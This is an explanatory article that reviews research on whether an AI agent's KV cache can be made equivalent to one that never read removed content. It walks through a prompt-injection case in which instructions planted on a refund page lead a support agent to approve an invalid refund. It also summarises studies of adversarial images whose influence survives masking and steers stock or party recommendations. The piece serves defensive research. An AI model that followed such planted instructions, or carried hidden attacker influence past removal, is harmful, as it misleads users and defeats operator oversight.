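# Can an AI agent's context be certified as never having seen removed content?

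## What it would mean for an agent never to have seen something

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. The model reads a request, writes an action such as a web search or a database lookup, receives the result and continues. Its context is all the text and other input the model can use at a given moment. Much of that material comes from outside, and some of it proves unwelcome only after the model has processed it. Examples in *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) include a home address whose owner withdraws consent mid-session, a secret pasted by accident, and an instruction an attacker has planted in a web page (a prompt injection).

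The operator (whoever runs the agent) can quickly delete such text from the transcript. It is harder to determine whether the agent is then in the same state as if it had never read the text. That depends on how the model stores what it has read.

### How a model reads and writes

A language model works in tokens, each a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, work through one step with numbers small enough to follow by hand. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer contains attention, a mechanism that lets each position in the text gather information from earlier positions. The layer computes three vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the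 query at position $i$ with the keys at all positions $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and averages the values with those weights:

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. In the tutorial's toy example, the context is "refund", "order", "please", and the last position gives the three tokens weights of 0.309, 0.440 and 0.251. A real layer runs many such calculations in parallel, in units called attention heads, and passes the results to the next layer. After a few layers, the numbers at any position can depend on all the text before it but not on any text after it.

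From the last position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give a support agent four possible next moves with logits of 2.5 (look up the order), 1.35 (escalate), 1.0 (ask for clarification) and −1.0 (deny the request), which yield probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Greedy decoding takes the top score, so this agent always looks up the order. Sampling draws in proportion to the probabilities, so the agent escalates in about one run out of five. The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, and fixing its starting number, the seed, reproduces them. Even with a fixed seed, identical text can give slightly different logits on a busy server.

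The model appends the chosen token to the context and repeats the step. Earlier positions don't attend to later ones, so their keys and values stay the same as the text grows. The serving software can therefore store them in a KV cache, which holds one key vector and one value vector per token for each layer and attention head. Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the given text in parallel and fills the cache. In decode, it produces new tokens one at a time and adds each token's keys and values to the cache.

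Servers also reuse the cache between requests. If two requests begin with the same tokens, the server keeps the entries for the shared beginning and prefills only the rest. This is called prefix caching. The savings matter because prefill takes tens of percent of GPU time in reported production workloads, and more for agents that carry long, repeated tool and document text, according to Wang and Liu (2026) in *Memory as a Cache*. But exact reuse stops at the first token that differs. Wang and Liu cite a production study in which common prefixes covered only 8% of requests and 18% of prefill tokens.

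The same limit applies to removal. When an operator deletes a passage from the middle of a context, the entries before it remain valid, but the entries after it still carry its influence. *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026) points out that these later entries may already hold the result of a computation on the deleted text.

### How an agent's context grows

Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a loop around the model. The model writes output, and the surrounding program parses it into an action. A tool or another outside system returns an observation. The program then updates the agent's state and assembles the next context from that state. After a few rounds, the context holds the operator's instructions, the user's messages, tool results and a good deal of the model's earlier writing. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, so any instruction from an attacker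 is in the same sequence as the operator's.

Information can also end up outside the agent's context. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists retrieval stores, indexes, caches, persistent memory and plans, as well as messages and separate copies of data when several agents work together.

### A refund page with a planted instruction

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent to refund a kettle that arrived 45 days ago. The agent fetches the shop's refund-policy page, which allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and requires the customer to return the goods. An attacker has added two sentences to the middle of the page, instructing support assistants to approve every refund at once and to tell customers to keep the goods. The agent reads the page and writes itself a plan to approve the refund without checking the delivery date. When the customer asks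 whether the kettle has to go back, the agent says no. A scanner flags the page and marks the two planted sentences only after the agent has replied.

Late detection is realistic. Yao and colleagues note that detectors often run separately from the agent, so by the time they flag content, the agent has already worked it into its summaries and plans.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, a method for editing the cache after the fact, supply a convenient notation. They write the context as

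$$x = p \oplus e \oplus s$$

where $\oplus$ joins pieces of text end to end. The prefix $p$ is everything before the removed passage: the operator's instructions, the customer's request and the top of the policy page. The removed span $e$ is the two planted sentences. The suffix $s$ is everything after them: the rest of the page, the plan, the customer's question and the agent's answer.

### Two standards for removal

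Suppose the operator removes $e$. Whether the removal is complete depends on which of two possible clean agents the repaired agent should match.

Under the *edited-text standard*, the repaired agent must match a fresh model that receives $p \oplus s$, the same transcript with the span cut out. Li and colleagues define exact erasing this way. In the refund case, the fresh model reads a genuine policy with a 30-day limit, followed by the agent's own plan to skip the date check and a promise that the customer may keep the kettle. So the agent may still pay the refund even when a removal meets the standard perfectly.

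Under the *never-arrived standard*, the repaired agent must match an agent whose run never contained the span. Yao and colleagues make this precise. They treat the agent as a machine whose state after step $t$ is

$$R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the outside input at that step and $F$ stands for the model together with the program around it. Let the unwanted content $z$ first arrive at step $\tau$. Delete $z$ from $o_\tau$, leave every other input alone, and run $F$ forward again. The result is a second history with states $R_t^{-z}$. A removal procedure $U$, applied at the final step $T$, is exact if $U(R_T, z) = R_T^{-z}$. The support agent in that second history would read a clean page, look up the delivery date and tell the customer that the refund period is over.

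| Part of the context | As it happened | Edited-text standard | Never-arrived standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy page | Genuine text and planted sentences | Genuine text | Genuine text |
| Plan | Approve, skip the date check | Approve, skip the date check | Check the date |
| Customer's question | Must the kettle go back? | Must the kettle go back? | Must the kettle go back? |
| Agent's answer | No, keep it | No, keep it | The 30 days have passed, so no refund |

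The standards agree as long as the agent has written nothing since $e$ came in, or nothing that $e$ changed. They differ once the agent has acted on $e$. Yao and colleagues measured the difference in one setting, where an agent running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B had to choose between two nearly equivalent providers after a user had revoked a preference against one of them. An agent that never saw the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. An agent that had lost the original statement but kept its own notes avoided it 80% of the time, without mentioning the reason. The gap is wide, but the exact figures deserve little weight because the test used only 30 episodes, each run in two orders.

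The never-arrived standard has its own weakness because removed content can change what other people say to the agent. If the customer had replied "Great, then I'll order the new model", no clean run would contain that message. Yao and colleagues hold all later inputs fixed and concede that their guarantee does not cover human turns that would have gone differently.

Cryptographers who tried to formalise the legal right to be forgotten met the same problem and disagreed about how to solve it. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) requires that, after deletion, the data collector's memory and everything third parties have seen should look as if the user had never sent the data. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is too strict for any service on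 which people talk to each other. It uses a comparison world in which the user never sent the data but everyone else's messages are unchanged, so if Bob has copied Alice's post to a bulletin board, his copy survives her deletion.

The edited-text standard is even more lenient than the one Cohen and colleagues use. Theirs excuses only what *other* parties did with the data, and it requires running the system under examination again without that data. The edited-text standard keeps the agent's own plan and answer as though Bob had written them. Its advantage is that everyone can agree on what $p \oplus s$ contains, whereas the never-arrived standard requires a rerun and sometimes a guess about what somebody would have said.

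### Three grades of sameness

Either standard says that the repaired agent must "match" a clean one, and a match can be more or less strict.

The strictest grade is *bitwise identical*, meaning that every stored number in one agent equals its counterpart in the other to the last bit. Wang and Liu reach it with a specially designed model, whose memory and outputs were bitwise identical over 100 random orders of insertion and deletion. A mathematical proof that a deletion method is exact does not guarantee bitwise identity, because computation can introduce rounding error. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, delete training data from models simple enough that a short formula provably gives the result of retraining. The formula agreed with retraining on all 2,400 deletion requests, but only up to rounding error. In one series of 240 requests, the weights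 were within $6\cdot10^{-12}$ of the retrained ones. That difference is negligible for most purposes, but it would fail a bit-by-bit comparison.

An agent that samples its tokens has no single correct output, so the natural standard is *the same distribution of outputs*, meaning that each possible continuation is equally likely from either agent. Yao and colleagues require only that the distance between the two distributions be at most some small $\varepsilon$. This is hard to establish from samples alone. With independent random seeds, they found no difference between their repaired agent and a full restart on four measures, but they note that this does not prove equivalence. With matched seeds, the two agents produced the same tokens in all 450 draws. This is strong evidence of equivalence, but it does not establish bitwise identity, because slightly different logits usually lead to the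 same token.

The loosest grade is *the same behaviour on a task*, which can be shown only for the tasks tested. Li and colleagues explicitly aim for "functional rather than exact cache equivalence". Their method leaves the suffix's cache entries unchanged, still influenced by the removed span, and puts trained entries in the span's place to counteract that influence. The method did nearly as well as full recomputation on a test that asks for a number hidden in a long text. But on 100 tool-choice problems from a benchmark outside its training data, the model still picked the attacker's tool 14 times.

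If the whole state is bitwise identical and the software is the same, the output distributions and the behaviour on every task are also the same. The reverse implications do not hold. A strict grade also does not make up for a lenient standard. An operator could show that the support agent's cache is bitwise identical to the cache of $p \oplus s$, and it would still contain the attacker's plan. Anyone who claims removal therefore has to state both the standard and the grade.

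### Influence and exposure

The phrase "never having seen" conflates a claim about the agent's present state, that no influence remains, with a claim about its history, that it was never exposed. The claim about history is false of any agent from which something was removed. The support agent read the planted sentences and the customer read its answer, and repairing the agent's state changes neither fact.

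It is also impossible to determine an agent's history from its present state alone. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) make this argument about training data in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They show that a developer can arrive at the same model parameters with or without a given record, because other records can produce the same training steps. They compare this to building a Lego castle with identical bricks lent by two friends, where you can't tell from the finished castle whose brick is in the wall. The same reasoning applies to an agent's context. If a repair is exact to the last bit, the repaired agent and an agent that never read $e$ hold identical data. The repair has then removed all of $e$'s influence, and for the same reason nobody could tell from the data which agent had read it.

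An imperfect repair can reveal the exposure even when the removed content is gone. *Practical Foundations of History Independence* (2015) describes how the arrangement of stored records can depend on whether a record was deleted or never inserted. In Wang and Liu's model, for example, later blocks of text keep their old index numbers after a deletion, and the gap in the numbering shows that something was there before.

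An observer with copies from before and after the deletion does not need such a gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attacked their own exact deletions by comparing the old model with the new one, and identified the deleted records with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.98 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The attack did no better than chance when it used only the new model. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) accordingly treats complying with a deletion request and hiding that the data was ever present as separate properties.

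The operator of the support agent therefore can't honestly certify that the agent never read the planted sentences. If the repair was good enough, the operator may be able to certify that the agent's present state equals that of an agent that never read them. To check the repair, an auditor needs the same logs that an operator who wanted to hide the exposure would destroy.

### What a certificate adds to a test

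Questioning the repaired agent can expose a failed removal, but a pass proves little. Yao and colleagues tried telling an agent to forget the content. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks, the agent never leaked the content when they asked only the task's own question. When they tried six probes, including "what were you told to forget?", at least one made the agent reveal the content in every episode.

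Even better probes cannot fully establish that an agent never saw the removed content. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove, for trained networks, that a network that still stores everything in a hidden layer can match any score computed from outputs. *Position* (2026), which argues against loose use of the term "machine unlearning", objects on similar grounds to methods that only suppress a model's outputs, because these methods do not generally make the model indistinguishable from one that never had the data.

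An operator with something to hide can also rig a test by choosing the questions or connecting the tester to a different agent. A certificate here means evidence that convinces someone who does not trust the operator. (Unlearning researchers also use "certified" for a statistical bound on how far a model is from a retrained one, but that bound measures similarity and does not show that the operator applied the method.) *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) includes the need for convincing evidence in its definition of an unlearning algorithm, which pairs an update mechanism with a certificate. Under that definition, empirical results alone do not suffice for the certificate.

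Thudi and colleagues say such evidence has to establish that the procedure removes the effect of the data and that the operator carried it out correctly. For the support agent, this might mean an argument that rerunning the model from the end of $p$ yields a clean state, together with records that let an outsider confirm that the operator reran the stated model on the stated text.

Even then, the certificate covers only the state it names. Garg and colleagues assume an honest data collector throughout because, in general, nobody can prove a deletion to a distrustful user, since a dishonest collector could always have kept a secret copy. The shop could provide flawless evidence about the support agent's cache and still have the old cache on another disk.

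## Why deleting cached entries does not delete their influence

Suppose the operator of the refund agent tries a quick repair by deleting the keys and values stored for the known positions of the planted sentences, then lets the agent carry on. New tokens can no longer attend to those sentences. But the cache entries for later positions remain, and the model computed all of them while the planted sentences were visible.

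### How later entries absorb earlier text

For each position, the model keeps a running list of numbers, the hidden state, which starts out as a representation of the token alone. Each layer computes a key and a value from the hidden state it receives, then adds the result of attention to that state. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$k_i^{(\ell)}=W_K^{(\ell)}h_i^{(\ell-1)},\qquad v_i^{(\ell)}=W_V^{(\ell)}h_i^{(\ell-1)},\qquad h_i^{(\ell)}=h_i^{(\ell-1)}+\sum_{j\le i}w_{ij}^{(\ell)}v_j^{(\ell)}$$

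The matrices $W$ come from training, and $w_{ij}$ are the attention weights. (Real layers also rescale the state and run a further calculation on each position separately, but neither step moves information between positions.)

At layer 1, a token's key and value depend only on that token. Its entries at layer 2 are computed from the layer 1 output $h_i^{(1)}$, which includes a weighted share of the value at every earlier position. Every cached entry for a suffix token from layer 2 upwards is therefore influenced by the removed span $e$. In a 36-layer model, deleting the span's own entries leaves that influence in the suffix's entries at 35 layers.

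The attention weights determine how much $e$ influences each suffix token. A weight of 0.4 on the span gives it a large influence, and a weight of 0.0001 gives it very little. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so with ordinary attention $e$ has at least a small influence on every suffix token, though rounding may erase the smallest influences.

### A three-token example

For example, suppose each token is a single number, with $p=0$, $e=3$ and $s=0$, and each layer adds to every token the average of the values up to and including that token.

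At layer 1, $p$ stays at 0. The average for $e$ is 1.5, which raises $e$ to 4.5. The average for $s$ is $(0+3+0)/3=1$, which raises $s$ to 1. In a run without $e$, $s$ would still be 0.

Now the operator deletes $e$'s entries at every layer, and a new token $q=0$ arrives. At layer 1, $q$ averages three zeros and stays at 0, as in a clean run. At layer 2, it averages the layer 1 outputs, which are 0 for $p$, 1 for $s$ and 0 for $q$, so its state becomes 1/3 instead of the 0 it would have in a clean run.

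| Value of $q$ | Clean run | $e$'s entries deleted | Nothing deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 2.31 |
| After layer 3 | 0 | 1.39 | 5.29 |

The deletion removes most of $e$'s effect on $q$, but 14% of it remains after layer 2 and 26% after layer 3, because $s$ took in $e$ a second time at layer 2 before the operator intervened. These percentages don't carry over to real models, whose layers rescale their states and weight tokens unequally, but $e$ reaches $q$ by the same route.

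Deleting $s$ as well doesn't remove the influence of $e$ if $q$ is already in the cache. The entry for $q$ at layer 3 holds 1/3, so another new token $r=0$ gets 1/9 there, even though $q$ never attended to $e$ and $r$ attended to neither $e$ nor $s$.

In trained models, this contamination fades slowly with distance. *NoHairCache* (2026), which proposes a rule for choosing cache entries to discard, compares two prompts that differ slightly and then continue with the same text. At each later position, it measures the difference between their hidden states, which carries over into the stored keys and values. This difference shrinks as a power law, $t^{-\alpha}$ after $t$ tokens, with $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.7 for most layers. After 1,000 tokens, a quarter of the initial difference is left at $\alpha = 0.2$, and less than 1% at $\alpha = 0.7$. Because a power law never reaches zero, adding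 more text never completely removes the earlier prompt's influence from later entries.

### What re-rotating the keys repairs

Deletion also leaves later tokens' keys with outdated positions. If the planted sentences were 40 tokens long, every later token is now 40 places nearer the start, but its stored key still encodes its old position.

Many models mark position with rotary position encoding, or RoPE. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and turns it around the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position. Different pairs turn at different speeds. Let $R_m$ stand for all the turns at position $m$. When a query at position $n$ meets a key at position $m$, the comparison gives

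$$(R_nq)\cdot(R_mk)=q\cdot R_{m-n}k$$

so only the distance between the two positions counts.

This makes positions easy to correct. After deleting a span of length $L$, the serving software rotates each later key back by $L$ positions, which gives the key for its new position, $R_{-L}R_mk=R_{m-L}k$. Values are not rotated, so they need no adjustment. This takes far less computation than running the model again.

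But $k$ was computed from a hidden state that already depended on $e$. Write that state as $h+\delta$, where $h$ is the state in a run without $e$ and $\delta$ is the contamination. The corrected key is then $R_{m-L}W_Kh+R_{m-L}W_K\delta$. Rotation preserves length, so the error in the key is as large after the repair as before. The repair also leaves the error in the value, $W_V\delta$, unchanged. Part of $\delta$ comes from the prefix, because the model attended to $p$ across a gap of $L$ extra tokens when it processed the suffix. Re-rotation corrects distances only for future queries.

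The three-token example does not encode positions, so its leftover 1/3 comes entirely from content, and re-rotation could not remove it. Li and colleagues likewise found that cutting a span from the cache and shifting the rest fails as an erasure method.

### The fak project's claim of exact removal

One software project, fak, has claimed that re-rotation does achieve exact removal. The program sits between an AI agent and its tools and includes its own small model engine. According to the project's *Addressable KV Cache*, fak's cache is the only one that can remove a tool result from the middle of a sequence, keep the rest of the sequence, and be byte-identical to a cache that never contained the result.

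The argument for this is about positions. fak also stores every key in its unrotated form, so it can give each surviving key one fresh rotation. The program llama.cpp instead rotates a key that has already been rotated, which by fak's account introduces an error of about one millionth, enough to change a greedily chosen token. Two common serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, store only rotated keys. fak's method therefore avoids a real rounding error but uses extra memory, and it does not change $\delta$.

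The tests the project describes do not expose the problem because no contaminated token is left when new text arrives. One test uses a small synthetic model with five tokens of system instructions followed by a four-token tool result that contains an injection. fak immediately evicts the tool result, then adds a two-token question. The resulting logits exactly match those of a session without the injection. Keeping the injection shifts the logits by up to 0.326, so the test can detect contamination.

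Another test does remove a span from the middle. It processes segments A, B and C in order, evicts B, and re-rotates the keys of C. It then evicts C too, adds a new segment D, and gets the same logits as a session that processed only A and D. With C gone, D can attend only to A and itself, so the test checks neither B's contamination of C nor C's re-rotated keys. In the three-token example, this corresponds to deleting both $e$ and $s$ before $q$ arrives, which correctly gives 0, whereas keeping $s$ gives 1/3. The page also cites a test named TestKVQuarantineEqualsNeverSaw to support its claim, but does not describe the test's steps.

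fak's own page explains why the general case must fail. Of a token's keys and values it says that "by deeper layers it has already mixed in everything before it", and it concludes that reusing text from the middle of another sequence is not exact. The same reasoning applies to text that stays in place after something before it disappears. fak's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* states the limit directly: a span can be un-seen only "if nothing downstream attended yet".

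With that condition attached, the claim is correct. If a scanner flags a tool result before the model processes anything further, the operator can cut the result from the end of the cache and leave an exactly clean state. The refund agent does not meet this condition because its scanner flagged the result after the model had processed more input.

fak also offers a signed "deletion certificate" for these evictions. It records which span the program evicted and that the difference was zero, and it ties both to an entry in an audit log. The operator signs it with its own key, and the number of evicted tokens is the program's own report. The signature shows that nobody has altered the record since, but it can't make an eviction exact when later tokens survived.

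An earlier README from fak advertised a cache "bit-for-bit identical to a run that never saw it". The project has since moved away from that claim without retracting it. The README for version 0.34.0, published on 25 June 2026, leads with cheaper long sessions and calls the built-in model a "correctness/reference path" (fak, 2026). According to the FAQ, the live agent loop does not use cache eviction. It keeps flagged text out of the model's input, so the text never has to be removed.

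### Ordinary text leaves a usable trace

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, ran the comparison missing from fak's tests. They removed records from the middle of a history, kept the later tokens, and measured what the model could still answer. They were studying how to update a model's memory when facts change, and none of their texts were adversarial.

Each of their 600 cases is a short history with an update. In one, the character Abe Sapien was created by Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then names Stanton as the creator. A question about the current state ("Who employs the creator of Abe Sapien?") should get the answer Pixar, and the same question about the earlier records should get Dark Horse Comics. The researchers took away the model's access to the old creator record and compared three treatments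 of everything after it:

- They hid the old record and left all later cache entries as they were.
- They cut the record's entries out and re-rotated the later keys to their new positions.
- They kept all positions fixed but recomputed the later entries with the old record hidden.

| Model | Question | Record hidden | Cut and re-rotated | Later entries recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Earlier facts | 74.0% | 74.0% | 32.7% |
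| Qwen3-4B | Current facts | 86.3% | 84.8% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Earlier facts | 80.2% | 81.3% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Current facts | 66.3% | 66.8% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Earlier facts | 82.3% | 82.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Current facts | 84.2% | 82.5% | 95.7% |

With the record visible, the models scored 88.2%, 85.8% and 97.0% on questions about earlier facts. They did nearly as well after the record's cached entries were cut and the later ones re-rotated, even though they could no longer attend to the record. Recomputing the later entries lowered their scores by between 20 and 41 percentage points. Positions stayed fixed in that treatment, so the drop must come from the content of the entries.

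The trace also affected answers that did not need the old record. Recomputation improved the two Qwen models' answers about current facts by 7 and 11 points, so the deleted record had still been biasing some answers towards the outdated fact. The smaller gain for Llama-3.2-3B could be due to chance.

In 520 of the 600 cases, the right historical answer still appeared in the remaining text, as "Dark Horse Comics" does in the example, and almost all of the loss from recomputing a shortened text occurred in those cases. The later entries had mostly preserved information about which of several visible names was the right one. The models might also have known some answers from training, but Zhou and colleagues found that the later entries gave the same advantage on questions that each model got wrong without any history.

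In a simpler task from the same researchers, one record gives a duration of 12 hours, and a later one changes it to 18 and says to use the earlier unit. With the first record hidden, Qwen3-32B still gave both the number and the unit in 36 of 60 cases, because the cache entries of other words still contained the unit. After the researchers deleted the record and recomputed the rest, it did so in 3.

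Zhou and colleagues treat these losses as a drawback of recomputation because they want the model to remember its history. An operator who has to remove a customer's address would see the same losses as a benefit. On this evidence, the low-compute repair leaves most of the usable information in place.

### A case where no reliable trace appeared

The result does not hold for all content. In *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what remains of an image after a model loses access to the image's cache entries. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which reads images and text.

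Each image in their main test contained two facts, A and B. The researchers supplied a conversation in which the assistant stated A and left out B, then checked whether the model could recover either fact without the image. They scored the model by the difference in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong one, adjusted with made-up words to remove effects unrelated to the image. They also varied whether the model could see the image while it processed the assistant's statement. Because the statement's wording stayed the same, this isolated any hidden trace of the image.

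Stating a fact raised its margin by 3.87 without the image. As expected, it also made later access to the image much less useful for 79 of the 80 images, because the fact was now in the text. For facts that the assistant had not stated, seeing the image while processing the answer gave no benefit (the measured effect was −0.18). The researchers got a similar result with a second model, Idefics3-8B, and concluded that any hidden traces vary by model and do not reliably favour the right answer.

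A plausible reason that the text records left a strong trace and the unstated visual facts left none is that the model carries earlier information into later tokens when it helps process them. In Zhou and colleagues' histories, later lines concern the same people and companies as the deleted record, so combining them is useful. The time on a clock is little help in processing a sentence about a red mug in the same picture. If this is right, the refund agent's case is closer to that of the text records, because its plan to approve the refund is about the planted instruction.

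Low attention weights from the suffix to the span may not show that the suffix is clean. Chen and colleagues found evidence against relying on attention in this way, though they measured a slightly different quantity. They divided images into 16 regions and compared the attention each region received during the first question with how much later answers suffered when that region was missing. Over 200 conversations, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), and keeping the regions with the most attention worked worse than keeping random ones.

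Their study also shows that a test can easily miss the effect of a deletion. Across 2,064 conversations about images, hiding the entire image made later answers worse on average, but slightly better in a quarter of the conversations. An operator who tested a removal on questions like those would see no difference, whatever the cache still contained.

### Training can strengthen the trace

A model can also learn to carry deleted content in the cache entries of unrelated text. *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues, 2026) studies compaction, which shortens an agent's context when it grows too long. The usual method deletes or summarises old text and runs the model again over what remains. KV-streams drops the old entries and leaves the rest of the cache unchanged, so the retained entries still hold any information they took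 from the deleted text.

One experiment tested how much a model can recover about evicted text from the cache entries that remain. The model is given an object, such as a particular fruit, and then writes a sequence of numbers. The software evicts the turn that named the object and asks the model to pick it from a list of five. Because the model wrote only numbers in between, it can do better than one in five only if the cache entries for those numbers encode the object.

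After reinforcement learning on this task, recall rose to 100% as the run of numbers grew longer, and was unreliable only for runs of 16 or 32 tokens. With longer runs, the skill carried over from fruits to the names of actors. In a harder version, the assigned object was sometimes a television, but the final list contained only fruits. Before training, the model almost never answered "television" once the assignment was gone, but after training it always did if there were enough tokens in between.

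These figures show how much a cache can hold after training, not how an off-the-shelf model behaves. They still matter for agents in use because developers have a good reason to train this way. Conventional compaction reprocesses the retained text after each cut. With room for 8,000 tokens and 6,000 kept each time, a run of 32,000 tokens needs 16 compactions, which reprocess 96,000 tokens in total. By avoiding this reprocessing, Penaloza and colleagues cut the computing time for training on a set of text games by a factor of 3.7 to 11.3, with no clear loss of performance. But this training rewards an agent for using traces of deleted text, which is the opposite of what an operator wants when that text is secret.

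### Attacks that outlast their source

An attacker can exploit the same channel. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) studied images altered too faintly for a person to notice. In their experiments, a user shows the model such an image, chats about other things, and then asks something like "Which stock should I buy?" The unaltered model normally declines to recommend one. The attack succeeds if the model gives the attacker's chosen recommendation and has not mentioned it in any earlier reply.

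Before the final question, the researchers masked the image so that no later token could attend to it. As long as the other tokens keep their positions, masking has the same effect as deleting the image's cache entries. An ordinary adversarial image, built to work while visible, succeeded 0% of the time once masked. The model declined coherently, as it would have without the attack.

Images optimised to survive masking did far better. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, they succeeded in roughly 80–90% of conversations when the target was a stock or a political party, and in 40–60% when it was a car or a phone. The first two targets were paired with pictures of landmarks and the others with everyday photographs, so the gap could be due to the target or the type of picture. The rates were similar when the researchers masked the image straight after the first turn, so that the model had no access to it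 during the later small talk.

The effect weakens with distance, but in conversations of 100 turns, up to about 40,000 tokens, the most durable set of images still worked on 85% of landmarks when counting the best of three attempts per landmark. The average over all attempts was 42%. On a second model, Gemma-4-12B, success was above 90% with up to three turns in between and 73% after six. An image masked from the beginning never worked.

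In 40 of Gemma's 48 layers, tokens attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens, so the final question could not have attended directly to the image in those layers even without a mask. The image's influence may have travelled through the other eight layers or passed from one stretch of text to the next, as $e$ reached $r$ through $s$ and $q$ in the three-token example.

To confirm that the cache was responsible, rather than the words of the conversation, Dobre and colleagues ran the same text with the altured image and again with the clean one. This gave two caches that matched token for token. They then combined parts of the two caches and asked the final question with the image masked. The table shows how often the attack worked, among cases where the unmodified attack had succeeded.

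| Conversation written with | Cache of first turn | Cache of later turns | Image made for masking at the end | Image made for masking after the first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | Altered | Altered | 100% | 100% |
| Altered image | Altered | Clean | 7% | 76% |
| Altered image | Clean | Altered | 20% | 0% |
| Altered image | Clean | Clean | 0% | 0% |
| Clean image | Altered | Altered | 57% | 92% |
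| Clean image | Altered | Clean | 0% | 32% |
| Clean image | Clean | Altered | 10% | 0% |
| Clean image | Clean | Clean | 0% | 0% |

The attack never worked with a fully clean cache, even when the model had written the conversation under the influence of the altered image. When the cache was fully contaminated, it worked in more than half of cases, even though the conversation had been written with the clean image. The edited-text standard therefore fails, because an operator could read the whole transcript, find nothing wrong, and still be running an agent under an attacker's influence.

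The attack also survived a form of compaction in which the model wrote a summary and the software kept only the summary's cache entries. The attacker's recommendation still appeared in 89% of conversations when the image stayed visible until the summary was complete, and in 70% when the researchers masked it after the first turn. The researchers counted the attack as failed if the summary mentioned the target, so the summary's wording could not have caused these recommendations. Both figures are again for the best of three images.

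The experiments assume an attacker with full access to the model's weights, and the researchers did not test whether the images transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect. Dobre and colleagues also cite concurrent work in which specially chosen text, rather than an image, contaminates the cache of harmless text after it. The contaminated entries then steer the model when a server reuses them for a different request.

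### Accidental residue

Most removed content comes from people who never thought about caches, such as a customer who pastes a password or someone who publishes a web page with the wrong date. The 0% result is encouraging for these cases. The ordinary adversarial image was already a strong attack, tuned to control the model's answer, but it had no measurable effect once the model could no longer attend to it. So a sentence planted by an attacker who didn't plan for its removal probably won't keep directing the agent through the cache alone. This extrapolates from images to text and covers only the cache. The transcript still contains the agent's written plan to approve the refund.

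The 0% also reflects a demanding test, which counted a success only if the model named a particular stock, party or product and did not refuse. An image that made the model's answers slightly more favourable to a company, or changed its choice between two similar options, would also have scored zero. Answers to Zhou and colleagues' questions were much easier to influence, and the remaining traces of ordinary, unoptimised sentences changed accuracy by as much as 41 points.

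The two findings are consistent if accidental residue usually carries information and rarely carries a command. A deleted record can still help the model connect a name with an employer when someone asks, but it is much less likely to make the model act unprompted. The residue remains a problem for an operator removing a secret, because that connection may be the information they needed to remove.

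An operator also cannot rely on the 0% when the source is unknown. The images that scored 0% and those that scored 90% differ in how their makers prepared them, and a person would not see either alteration. A certificate has to hold for whichever kind the agent read. In the cache-swap experiment, only rebuilding the cache without the altered image brought every attack down to zero.

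## Exact removal by recomputing everything after the deletion

To rebuild the cache without a passage, an operator goes back to the point where the passage began and runs the model again from there. With the context split into a prefix $p$, a removed span $e$ and a suffix $s$, this takes three steps:

1. Keep the cached keys and values for $p$.
2. Discard the entries for $e$ and for everything after it.
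3. Prefill the text of $s$ again, directly after $p$.

The procedure feeds the agent's own words in $s$ back in as given text, including the refund agent's bad plan, so it can meet only the edited-text standard.

Recomputation meets that standard, at least in real-number arithmetic. The entries for $p$ are clean because no position attends to later text. For the suffix, we can compare the hidden states with those of a fresh model reading $p \oplus s$, one layer at a time. The states entering the first layer are equal because each depends only on its token. If the states entering any layer are equal at all positions up to $i$, then the queries, keys and values computed from them are equal too, and so is the attention output at position $i$. The next layer therefore also starts from equal states, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

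Hardware rounds its results, so replaying a suffix from a kept prefix and rebuilding the whole prompt from nothing may not produce identical outputs, as Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*. Deleting text can also change how the text on either side splits into tokens. Their software checks that the edited text yields exactly the expected tokens. If the tokens differ, the operator has to restart from the last token that both versions share.

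### The cost of catching a passage late

When the model prefills $L$ tokens after a cached prefix, the first new token attends to $|p|+1$ positions, the second to $|p|+2$, and so on. Li and colleagues count the total, for each attention head in each layer, as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}(|p|+i)=L\,|p|+\frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

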